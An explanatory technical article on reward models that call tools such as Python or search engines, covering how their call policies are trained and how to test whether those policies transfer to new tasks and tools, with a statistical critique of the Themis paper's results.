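# Whether tool-calling policies learned by reward models transfer to new tasks and tools

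## How a reward model uses tools to judge answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's answers, or ranks several answers to the same question. Developers use reward models mainly to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. Researchers also call them judges or verifiers. Most reward models read the question and the answer and score immediately. Since 2023, researchers have also built reward models that first call a tool, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a search engine, and read the result before scoring. These models learn to call tools on a particular set of tasks and with a particular set of tools. It is less clear whether what they learn works on other tasks and with other tools, which matters because developers seldom know in advance everything a reward model will have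 to judge.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) describes the two main uses of a reward model's score. During training, the score determines which answers a second model learns to make more likely. After training, it is used to pick the best of several answers that the second model has written to one question, a procedure called best-of-n. The classic reward model returns a single number r(x, y) for a question x and an answer y. It is trained on pairs in which someone preferred an answer y_w to an answer y_l, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Newer reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before they score, and most tool-calling reward models are of this kind.

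### Where the weights fall short

Without a tool, a reward model can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training. Peng and colleagues tested six dedicated reward models this way on pairs of answers in which the worse one broke exactly one of several stated constraints, such as those on length, format, keywords or style. The models picked the better answer in 53.8 to 59.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A system that combined one of these models with Python checks written by a language model reached 78.0 percent.

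These models struggle with length limits because they count poorly. A language model reads tokens, which are chunks of text that need not match letters or words. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", not as separate letters. Counting words is also hard. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), eleven models counted the words in short sentences, and accuracy fell from at least 95 percent at one or two words to an average below 20 percent at ten.

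Newer models can count further, but only up to a limit. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. Where the data showed a clear boundary, exact counting broke down abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at 627 in the best case. Letting the models reason first did not change the median. Part of the problem seems to be turning an internal count into a written answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) used a simple linear readout to recover the correct count almost perfectly from a model's middle layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. But Dai and Fan found that the internal count also becomes less precise once the string grows past the model's limit.

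Arithmetic is a similar case. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a maths checker that runs code because language models calculate unreliably. Their judge ran on models weaker than today's, but most reward models trained to call tools have only four to eight billion parameters, so unreliable arithmetic is still a problem for them.

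Recent facts pose a different problem, because a model cannot reason its way to a fact that postdates its training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws amended after the models' training ended. Without tools, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 percent of the time, even though many questions had only two possible answers, and its legal reasoning was never right. The models rarely declined to answer and mostly applied the old provision with confidence. The same problem arises when models judge claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o label claims as true or false and measured how well the labels tracked the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.19 on settled knowledge and −0.001 on reported events.

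### One judgment, step by step

Suppose an instruction asks for a product description of exactly 120 words, and the answer being judged reads well but has 127. The reward model first reasons in writing that the length is a hard requirement and that a program can check it. It then writes a tool call, a request to an outside program. Here the call is one line of Python, `print(len(answer.split()))`, which splits the answer at its spaces and prints the number of pieces. The interpreter runs the line and returns the text `127`, which is called the observation. The model reads the observation together with the question, the answer and its earlier reasoning. It may then make another call, for instance to look for a required keyword, or give its verdict, the final score or choice between answers. The verdict here should be a low score, even though the answer reads well.

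Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define this loop for their system, TIR-Judge, in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. At step k, the model reads the input and the record so far, s_{k−1}, and writes reasoning r_k and code c_k. The interpreter, I, runs the code and returns the observation o_k = I(c_k). The record then becomes s_k = s_{k−1} ⊕ r_k ⊕ c_k ⊕ o_k, where ⊕ means appending text. The loop repeats until the model writes a verdict.

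In one TIR-Judge example, the task was to write a letter to a friend in all capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote code that counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B. The code also found lower-case letters in B, and TIR-Judge correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counted in prose without a tool. It counted 23 in A and 20 in B, but then wrote that B had more and chose B.

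A reward model that uses a tool can still misjudge an answer. Code that splits text at spaces, for example, counts "well-known" as one word, even if the user would count it as two. The model can also make mistakes if it has to copy the answer into its program. Dai and Fan had two models copy a string of identical items into a tool call, and both made errors beyond a few hundred items. Ordinary prose is probably easier to copy because its words vary.

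The model must also give the observation its proper weight. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tend to rely on the knowledge in their weights when a reference answer contradicts it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found the opposite error, in which judges relied too much on the text they were given. The task was to detect when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such faults when it was given the opening summaries of both documents. When the researchers added a line from a lookup record that didn't list the replacement, it caught only 1 of 24, and three other judges also got worse. In both studies the researchers supplied the misleading text and the judge made no tool calls, but an observation enters the model's input in much the same way.

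### The call policy

The call policy is the learned rule for whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what input to give it. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Themis, the first worked-out system of this kind, divides the decisions in roughly this way. In the word-count example, the model must recognize that the length needs checking, pick Python over a search engine, and write code that counts words rather than characters. TIR-Judge has only a Python interpreter, so it doesn't have to choose between tools. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats stopping as another option alongside the tools, so at every step the model makes a single choice that settles both whether to call a tool and which one.

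A model can get one of these decisions wrong and the others right. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), which studies models that use tools to solve tasks, therefore scores them separately. A readable format earns 0.2 of the full mark, the right tool names earn 0.3, and the right arguments earn 0.5. The scheme deducts 0.1 for each surplus call, and any call scores zero where no call is appropriate. This scoring requires an answer key of correct calls. A reward model's training data often contain only the correct verdict, so researchers have to infer the quality of the calls from how they affect the verdict.

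Some judges use tools without a learned policy. Findeis and colleagues prompt a language model with fixed questions, such as whether a text might benefit from running code, and run the tool if the answers favour it. Anyone can read and edit those questions. A learned policy is stored in the model's weights, and different rules could produce the same calls during training. The model might call a tool when a check would improve the verdict, or when the item looks like mathematics. These rules would lead to different calls only on unfamiliar material, so a formal test for a general skill has to compare the model's calls with how much checking helps.

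### Two ways of training it

The simpler training method is imitation. A stronger model writes complete judgments, including the reasoning, tool calls and verdict. Developers keep the good ones and train the reward model to predict their text token by token. Li and colleagues trained Themis on traces written by GPT-4. Xu and colleagues began training one version of TIR-Judge on about 10,000 judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with the correct verdict. Hu and colleagues argue that imitation ties a model to fixed sequences of steps and restricts how it generalizes beyond them, and they give this as a reason for using reinforcement learning in their own design.

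In reinforcement learning, the reward model writes its own judgments, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used imitation and then reinforcement learning to train a verifier that checks mathematics with Python. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing added for tool calls. The verifier learns to call Python because judgments that include a useful call are more often correct.

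The usual training algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several judgments of the same item, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each update makes above-average judgments more likely and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once.

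Zhang et al. and Xu et al. both exclude tool output from the loss so that the model learns to write tool calls instead of memorizing the output.

Some training rewards also depend directly on the tool call. Hu and colleagues add a bonus for choosing the correct tool, but only when the verdict is right. Xu and colleagues give a correct verdict the full reward only if the code ran without errors, the model made at most three calls and the format was right; otherwise the verdict receives a tenth of that reward. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, their format rule also requires that the model call no tool. This rule bases the decision to call a tool on the type of prompt, regardless of whether a check would help with the particular item. It may be a sensible way to avoid unnecessary calls within the training mixture, but a model could also apply it to a chatty request with a word limit,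 where a tool could check the length.

### Three kinds of transfer

After training, a reward model may be applied to new tasks with the same tool. "New" here means out-of-domain, a different kind of task rather than new problems of a familiar kind. For example, a verifier that learned to check mathematics with Python might have to judge whether an answer follows a word-count instruction. It would have to recognize that counting the words would help, then write a kind of program it may never have written in training.

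Transfer to an unseen tool requires additional skills. For example, if a reward model that has only called Python is given a search engine, it has to work out what the tool does from a short description, turn a doubt about a fact into a query, and read web text instead of numbers.

The interface of a familiar tool can also change, with a different name, description, argument format or output format. For example, the model might still run Python, but by calling `run_script` and getting the result in a structured record. The reasons for calling the tool stay the same, so if the model stops calling it or keeps using the old format, its policy depended on the interface. Success at one kind of transfer does not imply success at another, since a model could count words correctly on a new task and still write useless search queries.

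When a reward model's tool-calling policy fails to transfer, the result on a benchmark is some wrong verdicts. The failure does more damage when the reward model is used to train another model, because that model learns to produce whatever scores well. Suppose the reward model stops counting words on a new type of instruction. It still returns a score in the usual format, now based on fluency and general impression, so the missing check can't be detected from the score. Training then no longer rewards the second model for respecting length limits. Peng and colleagues warn that unreliable reward models can affect the reliability of the models they train. Too many tool calls can also do harm. When Peng and colleagues had their system check facts with a search engine instead of the language model's own knowledge, overall accuracy fell from 72.5 to 70.3 percent, possibly because the search results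 contained irrelevant material.

Training on such verdicts is already common. Hu and colleagues use OpenReward to choose training data for other models, and *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic data among the uses of model judges. These verdicts are most needed on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can easily check them.

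Two papers named *ToolRM*, one by Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2025) and the other by Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), describe reward models that score other models' tool calls. These are easy to confuse with the reward models described here. Each item in IBM's benchmark contains a list of functions, a user's request, a correct call and a wrong one. In one item, the wrong call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6. IBM's reward model has to give the correct call the higher score, and it calls no tools itself. It therefore has no call policy, so its accuracy on unfamiliar functions is not evidence about when a reward model should run a check of its own. Its training data do include a clean example of a changed interface, because Agarwal and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings and reordered the fields in each function's description without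 changing the meaning.

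## Telling a general checking skill from memorized call patterns

The ideal call policy fits on one line. Let p0 be the chance that a reward model reaches the correct verdict on an item without a call, p1 the chance with one, and c the cost of the call. The model should call the tool when

p1 − p0 > c.

The left side is the checking benefit. The cost c is in the same units, so c = 0.02 means that a developer would want a call only if it raised the chance of a correct verdict by more than two percentage points. The rule doesn't include the item's subject. A small model and a large one can have very different p0 on the same item, so the small one may need to call where the large one shouldn't. The benefit can't exceed 1 − p0, and it is negative when the observation misleads the model.

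Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, give much the same rule for task-solving models, which use tools to answer questions themselves. They separate need (the model does badly on its own) from utility (the call improves the result), because a model can need help that the available tool doesn't provide. If a developer allows only K calls on a whole test set, the best policy uses them on the K items with the largest positive benefit.

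A model can't apply the rule directly because p0 and p1 are unavailable before the call, so it has to estimate the benefit from the item itself. A model with a general checking skill makes that estimate well on unfamiliar material, while one with a memorized call pattern responds to surface features of its training domains regardless of the benefit.

### Why training can teach the domain instead

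Suppose Python raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.60 to 0.90 on the mathematics problems in the training data and changes nothing on the casual chat. A reward model that calls Python whenever the prompt contains equations then earns the same reward as one that follows the ideal rule. The equation rule is probably easier to learn, because the symbols appear in the prompt, while the benefit of calling Python depends on how reliable the model is.

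The shortcut works in training because tools help more in some domains than in others. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compared task-solving models with and without tools and found the largest average gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and weak or negative gains on mathematics. Some judges use domain rules by design. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts systems such as VerifiAgent, which picks its checks by type of reasoning, with systems such as OpenReward, which use retrieval only when the evidence they have is too weak. The survey classifies systems by design, though, and a model trained to look for weak evidence may still have learned something simpler.

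The reward can strengthen the shortcut. TIR-Judge's reward forbids calls on some types of prompt, and OpenReward's adds a bonus for choosing the right tool, which may be predictable from the domain alone on the training tasks. A reward based only on the verdict effectively sets c to zero, so training does little to discourage calls that bring no benefit.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) observed this result in models that solve mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, tool-calling turns rose 65 percent over training. When they also rewarded sparing tool use, calls fell 66.7 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. A reward model rewarded only for correct verdicts has the same incentive.

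### Three policies on one test set

An invented example shows why we can't tell from the usual benchmark figures which rule a model has learned. A reward model with a Python interpreter is tested on a new set of items. Half are claims about dates, such as an answer stating that 15 March 2019 was a Friday. For these, p0 is 0.60 and p1 is 0.90. The other half are easy sums, which the model judges correctly 99 percent of the time with or without a call. The cost c is 0.02, so the model should call the interpreter for every date claim and for none of the sums.

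Policy A follows the rule. Policy B learned in training to associate sums with Python, and calls a tool only for sums. Policy C always calls a tool. Policy A's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.945, and the accuracies of the other two are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Accuracy | Call rate | Calls where the benefit exceeds c | Calls where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the rule | 0.945 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
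| B, calls only on sums | 0.795 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| C, always calls | 0.945 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A matches C in accuracy and B in call rate. B is as accurate as a model that never calls, because it calls only on items it would have judged correctly anyway. Accuracy and call rate together single out A here only because the example gives the best policy's score in advance. On a real benchmark, nobody knows that score until someone has measured the benefit of calling on each item and compared it with the calls made, as in the last two columns.

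Wu and colleagues found a real case close to policy B. They gave GPT-5.5 a web search tool and asked it to describe people, places and other entities taken from chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without the tool, 0.86 when forced to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search, which it did on 32 percent of the items. The best choices in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39 percent of the items. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have but did no better than without the tool. The 0.94 score is a little too strict a standard because it takes the better of two runs after seeing both scores, and some of the difference between runs is luck.

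Even if policy A had a perfect record, the model may have just learned somewhere that dates go with code, and the word "March" may be enough to trigger a call. To rule this out, the test set would need some date claims that benefit more from a call than others. A model hardly needs Python to confirm that 18 January is fifteen days after 3 January, but it may well need it to check the weekday of a date several years ago. A model following a rule about dates would call Python for both.

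### Benchmarks of whether a call was needed

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark built on this principle. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and with easy, medium and hard tasks of the same kind. In the date environment, the easy tasks count days within a month, and the hard ones include finding the weekday of an arbitrary date. When first tested without tools, six models solved an average of 69.4 percent of the easy test tasks and 15.5 percent of the hard ones.

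When the prompt gave no advice on when to use tools, the models called them often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, models made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks, and Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. A lower call rate therefore didn't show that models were better at choosing when to call.

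Benchmarks differ in how they decide that a call was needed. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) scores whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question or admits that its tools can't answer the question, and reports considerable room for improvement in the best models. The right decision there depends on the request and the available tools, not on what a particular model knows. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has GPT-5 Nano label each call during training and uses the label as part of the reward. A call counts as necessary only if "a competent model" couldn't answer correctly without the tool. This labeling is cheap, but it estimates p0 for a hypothetical competent model, so it can mark a call as unnecessary when the weaker model in training needed it.

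In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead ran each of four models ten times on every question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on any question it failed at least once. The models' actual calls disagreed with these labels on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual ones. Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2 percent of the arithmetic questions and missed necessary ones on 3.5 percent. On factual questions, it made needless calls on 13.2 percent and missed necessary ones on 17.9 percent. A policy tied to domains would produce this kind of reversal, but so would other causes, since the tool also changed from a calculator to a search engine.

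These labels measure whether a model needs a tool, which sets only an upper limit on how much the tool can help. Wu and colleagues ran each item both with the tool withheld and with its use forced. When GPT-OSS-120B's unaided description of an entity was poor or only partly correct, search improved it in 44 percent of cases. When the unaided description was already good, search made it worse in 32 percent. A label based on need alone would count every search in the first group as a good decision, including those that didn't improve the description.

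*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool overuse" as calling tools for tasks that a model could solve from its own knowledge. To measure it, Zeng and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by how often each model solved them without tools. Six models available through commercial interfaces, including GPT-5.2, averaged 0.53 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one, so difficulty hardly affected how often they called tools. With tools, their accuracy fell from 93.2 to 86.4 percent on the easy problems and rose from 16.4 to 46.0 percent on the hard ones. Part of both changes may be regression to the mean, because the sorting seems to rely on the same tool-free runs that serve as the baseline.

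Counting only needless calls can make a cautious model look better than it is. *AdaVDR* (2026), a system that researches questions about videos, treats a call as necessary if it fetched useful information that the model couldn't recover when the call was bypassed. Giving more weight to necessary calls in training raised their share of all calls made from 54.6 to 76.2 percent on one benchmark and from 53.2 to 74.5 percent on another. But this share leaves out necessary calls that the model failed to make, so a model that made one necessary call and missed fifty others would score 100 percent.

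All of these studies test task-solving models. The same method would work for a reward model, with correct verdicts in place of correct answers, but it needs many runs. With ten runs in each condition, the estimated benefit of checking a date claim in the example above would have a standard error of about 0.18, nine times the penalty for a call. That is too noisy to score single items, so a researcher would have to group items with similar estimated benefits and compare call rates between the groups.

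Sun and colleagues also found that a model may hold better information about whether it needs a tool than its calls suggest. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from a model's internal state whether it would fail a task without tools. On the benchmark's test tasks, the probe ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. One such probe, applied without retraining to six sets of open-domain questions, did so 67 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the signal therefore carries over to new material. Fine-tuning the models on examples of good decisions was less successful, raising accuracy by two to three points in three models but clearly reducing calls in only one.

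### Measuring what training added

Matching calls to benefit tells a researcher how good a policy is, but not whether training produced it. The model may have called just as well before. To find out, a researcher can test the reward model and its untrained starting point on the new domain, each with the tool on and off, and compute

learned tool benefit = (trained, tool on − trained, tool off) − (untrained, tool on − untrained, tool off).

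Each term is the accuracy of the verdicts. Suppose the untrained model scores 70 percent without the tool and 72 with it, and the trained model scores 80 and 86. The tool adds 2 points before training and 6 after, so the learned tool benefit is 6 − 2 = 4 points. A paper that reported only the rise from 72 to 86 would show a gain of 14 points, but 10 of those also appear with the tool off. With four independent runs of 1,000 items each and accuracies near 80 percent, the learned benefit would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even a real 4-point benefit could be hard to detect. Using the same items in all four runs usually reduces this error.

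The trained model's tool-off run controls for better general reasoning. If training taught the model to read answers more carefully, its accuracy rises whether the tool is on or off, and the improvement cancels. The untrained model controls for the strength of the base model. A new tool-calling reward model often beats an older one partly because it started from a better language model, so the comparison only works if both halves of the formula use the same starting model.

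The comparison also needs to control for prompts, since Xu and colleagues point out that most judges before TIR-Judge relied on them to use tools. If the test prompt says "use code to check every count", even an untrained model will call the tool at the right moments. Giving the trained and untrained models the same prompt removes most of this advantage. Training might still make a model better at following the instruction, so a second comparison should use a prompt that describes the tool but gives no advice about using it.

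A small change in wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions they could answer from memory, with a related but useless tool available. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23.4 to 64.4 percent.

The same experiment shows that having a tool available can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't call it. The six models answered 98.2 percent of the questions correctly without any tool and 63.5 percent with the useless tool available. Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials. In one case it could name an anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Training that only removed this confusion would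 look as if the model had learned to benefit from the tool, even if it never made a useful call.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, already use this difference measure, on two models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge them. They split the gap between tool on and tool off into four parts:

- wrong answers that became right after a call
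- wrong answers that became right with the tool available but not called
- right answers that became wrong after a call
- right answers that became wrong with the tool available but not called

Training mainly reduced the two kinds of harm and did little for the problems that the models still couldn't solve alone. The researchers looked at 100 lasting failures in which one model had made no tool call, and judged that it should have made one in 82 of them. Over all of training, the tool accounted for 30 percent of the total change in one model and 22 percent in the other.

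A dummy tool that returns nothing useful can separate the effect of a tool's output from the effect of the calling procedure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested this on school mathematics problems with distracting text added. Qwen3-4B scored 85.4 percent with ordinary written reasoning, 84.8 percent in a format for tool calls, 30.6 percent with a dummy calculator and 52.1 percent with a real one. The calling procedure lowered the score by 54.2 points, and the real calculator's output recovered 21.5 of them. A reward model could therefore improve a lot in training just by losing less accuracy to the calling procedure.

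Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, edited finished records from DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two models that answer questions about images. They either blanked the tool's result and kept the call, or removed the call and kept the result. DeepEyesV2 behaved more as it normally does with only the call than with only the result. They describe much of the calling as "a learned reflex". They also report that 93.2 percent of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 percent of those Thyme did, could be solved without them. These percentages are somewhat generous, because a problem counted as solvable without tools if either of two tool-free models solved it.

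A positive learned tool benefit doesn't show which policy the model learned. If the untrained model gains nothing from the tool, policies A and C from the example both score 0.945 − 0.795 = 0.15, although C calls the tool on everything. The benefit can also be negative even if every call is well chosen. As a model improves without the tool, fewer mistakes remain for the tool to correct, so the gap between its accuracy with and without the tool narrows. This happened to one of the models that Ma and colleagues trained, whose accuracy rose both with and without the tool, but faster without it.

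### The model that training without the tool would have produced

The tool-off run removes the tool from a model that was trained with it. Training on the same data without the tool might have produced a different model, which the formula doesn't account for. A reward model that always had Python may never have learned to count or calculate carefully without it. Its tool-off accuracy is then too low, and the formula overstates what the tool adds. The error can also go the other way. Training on thousands of exact results may teach a model where answers tend to go wrong, and this skill remains when the tool is removed. The formula then counts a benefit of tool training as general reasoning.

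How the researcher switches the tool off also affects the measured accuracy. When Ma and colleagues left the tool's description in the prompt but forbade its use, accuracy was 5.8 points lower in one model and 13.0 points lower in the other than when they removed the description. This kind of tool-off condition would inflate the apparent value of the tool. The prompt in Guo and colleagues' tool-free condition did forbid code, which makes it more striking that their models lost so little.

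The direct remedy is to train another copy without the tool, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and compare it with the tool-trained model. Ma and colleagues did this for both of their models. The copies trained without the tool reached tool-free accuracies of 0.644 and 0.678, against 0.636 and 0.681 for those trained with it, so the missing term was close to zero in their setting. Guo and colleagues also trained a tool-free model, which matched or beat DeepEyesV2 on many of their benchmarks, but they had rewritten and filtered its training data, so the tool isn't the only difference between the two models.

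The image-cropping result may not hold for reward models that count words or do long arithmetic. A model can learn to look more closely at an image it already has, but more training may do little to improve its ability to count the words in a long text without a tool. On such tasks, the copies trained with and without a tool could base their verdicts on quite different evidence.

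## Accuracy on unseen preference benchmarks

Researchers usually judge whether a reward model generalizes by its accuracy on a preference benchmark it wasn't trained on. Each item in such a benchmark contains two answers to the same question, and the model has to pick the better one. The evidence that Themis (2023) and OpenReward (2025) generalize consists largely of these scores. Both beat some tool-free reward models of the same size on unseen benchmarks. But neither paper reports how often its model called a tool on those benchmarks, or how it scored with the tool off, so readers can't calculate how much the learned tool use helped.

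### What Themis learned from

Li and colleagues built Themis on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained it on TARA, a dataset they made for the purpose. TARA has 13,604 training examples and 1,469 test examples, each with a question, a good answer and a bad one. The data includes seven tools, two of which, Google Search and a Wikipedia search, account for about 69 percent of the training examples.

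Some of the data is very uniform. For the weather tool, Li and colleagues filled templates such as "What is the {weather} in {city} on {date}?" from short lists of cities, dates and measurements. They took the right answer from the weather service and altered it to make the wrong one. Other questions came from existing datasets, such as school mathematics problems for the calculator. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and tool calls for all the questions, and people ran the calls and recorded the results.

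Themis learns to imitate these records while it learns to score. Its training loss is

L = L_RM + α ( Σ_t [ L_tool(t) + β L_obs(t) ] + ω L_rationale ).

L_RM is the ordinary preference loss. L_tool(t) measures how well the model predicts the reasoning and tool call at step t, L_obs(t) measures how well it predicts the text the tool returned, and L_rationale measures how well it predicts the explanation before the score. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and switched β and ω between 0 and 1.

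With β set to zero, the model still calls the tool and reads the result, but it no longer learns to predict the result's wording. Average accuracy on TARA's test set then fell from 93.3 to 90.9 percent, and almost all of the loss came from questions that need the calendar and the weather service one after the other.

Setting α to zero removes the tools and turns Themis into an ordinary reward model. This is the paper's baseline, which uses the same base model and question-answer pairs, and it scored 75.6 percent. But setting α to zero also removes the written reasoning, so the 17.7-point gap combines the effect of the tools with the effect of reasoning before scoring.

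The results for each tool show where the gap comes from:

| Tool | Training examples | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy of Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 5,399 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google Search | 3,932 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Translator | 1,682 | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Calculator | 877 | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Code interpreter | 486 | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Weather | 476 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar and weather together | 432 | 81.3% | 99.3% |
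| Calendar | 320 | 84.0% | 100% |

About two thirds of the additional correct verdicts come from the translator. The baseline scores 33.7 percent on the translation questions, far below the 50 percent it would get by guessing, so something in those pairs led it to prefer the wrong answer. Without those questions, accuracy is about 94 percent, compared with about 86 percent for the baseline.

On the two search tools, which make up most of the training data, Themis was slightly less accurate than the tool-free baseline, scoring 84.2 percent against 86.1 percent on the pooled test questions. Li and colleagues attribute the Google Search result to the mixed sources of its questions, especially Reddit, which overlap with other domains.

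Search did help in a second set of experiments, in which Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool. The Google Search model scored 76.1 percent, against 65.1 percent for its tool-free counterpart. But they tested each model on questions for its own tool, so none had to handle a tool or a kind of task it hadn't trained on.

### When not to call

Li and colleagues write that an ideal reward model should know whether to call a tool, and that they mixed tool-related and non-tool data to teach this. TARA itself seems to contain no examples that would teach it. They discarded records that lacked a relevant tool call, had formatting errors, or had more than three steps. The training counts in the table above add up to 13,604, so every example belongs to a tool.

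A model that imitates this data perfectly would begin every judgment with a tool call, like policy C in the date-and-sums example. It could learn which tool suits a question, but it would see no examples of questions that are better judged without one. The Themis judgments printed in the paper begin this way, with opening thoughts such as "I need to invoke the Calculator tool".

The closest thing to an exception in the training is the 1 percent of cases in which Li and colleagues deliberately dropped the tool's result to prepare the model for services that fail. In one example, the Wikipedia search returns nothing and Themis judges from its own knowledge. These cases teach the model to recover from a useless call, which is valuable, but the model has still made the call.

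Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis uses what its tools return. They took questions it had judged correctly and changed the tool output. One question was about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, and both the answer and the weather service gave "Sunny". Changing the service's output to "Raining" made the answer wrong. Accuracy against the changed labels fell only slightly, so Themis's verdicts mostly followed the tool output.

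That is good evidence that the calls affect the verdict on weather questions. But this is an easy case, because a language model has no memory of a particular day's weather that could conflict with the observation. The question and the tool were also both familiar, so the test doesn't show whether Themis would call the weather service in a new setting.

### Themis on chat replies

The paper's main out-of-domain test uses 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues tested the models after training them on TARA, and again after training them on 500 HH-RLHF examples.

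| Reward model | Before the 500 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, no tools | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, no tools | 35.8% | 65.8% |
| Themis | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Themis with β = 0 | 55.8% | 71.7% |

The test in the first column is too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that Themis consistently outperforms the ordinary reward models. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.55 and n = 150, this is √(0.55 × 0.45/150) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points. Themis's score is 5 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above chance, so it is compatible with guessing.

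The test may be even smaller than the stated 150 pairs. An accuracy of 55.00 percent would require 82.5 correct verdicts out of 150 but exactly 66 out of 120, and nearly all the other scores also fit 120. With 120 pairs, the standard error is 4.5 points, and random guessing would get at least 66 right about one time in six. A test would need roughly 780 pairs to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 55 percent from random guessing.

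The large gap between Themis and the tool-free Vicuna model is statistically significant, but it mostly reflects Vicuna's low score. Vicuna's accuracy was 35.8 percent, more than three standard errors below chance. Reversing all its verdicts would have produced a score of 64.2 percent, well above Themis. Training on TARA had apparently given Vicuna a preference opposed to the human raters' choices, possibly because TARA rewards informative answers, whereas a rater judging harmlessness may prefer a reply that declines to give information. The tools or the written reasoning may have kept Themis from learning the same preference, but that would not show that Themis calls tools at the right moment.

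After the 500 further examples, when the material was no longer unseen, Themis led the Vicuna model by 4.2 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be at least 5 points. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that because both models judged the same pairs, but the lead is only five more correct verdicts out of 120.

A larger experiment in the appendix gave a similar result. When Li and colleagues added 50,000 HH-RLHF examples and a set of web-search comparisons to the training data, Themis reached 77.6 percent on HH-RLHF and the tool-free Vicuna model reached 72.3 percent. The Themis approach therefore seems to have some advantage on chat replies once the model has trained on many of them. However, this is evidence about learning a domain and doesn't show how Themis performs without that training.

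HH-RLHF would be a poor test of the tool-calling policy even with thousands of pairs. Chat replies often differ in tone, tact or caution, which neither a calculator nor a search engine can judge, so the best policy might call a tool on very few pairs.

### Themis on factual questions

The result on TruthfulQA is firmer. This benchmark tests how truthfully models answer, using 817 multiple-choice questions across 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Themis scores each option separately, and the highest-scoring option is its answer. It got 36.8 percent right, compared with 30.7 percent for the tool-free Vicuna model. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

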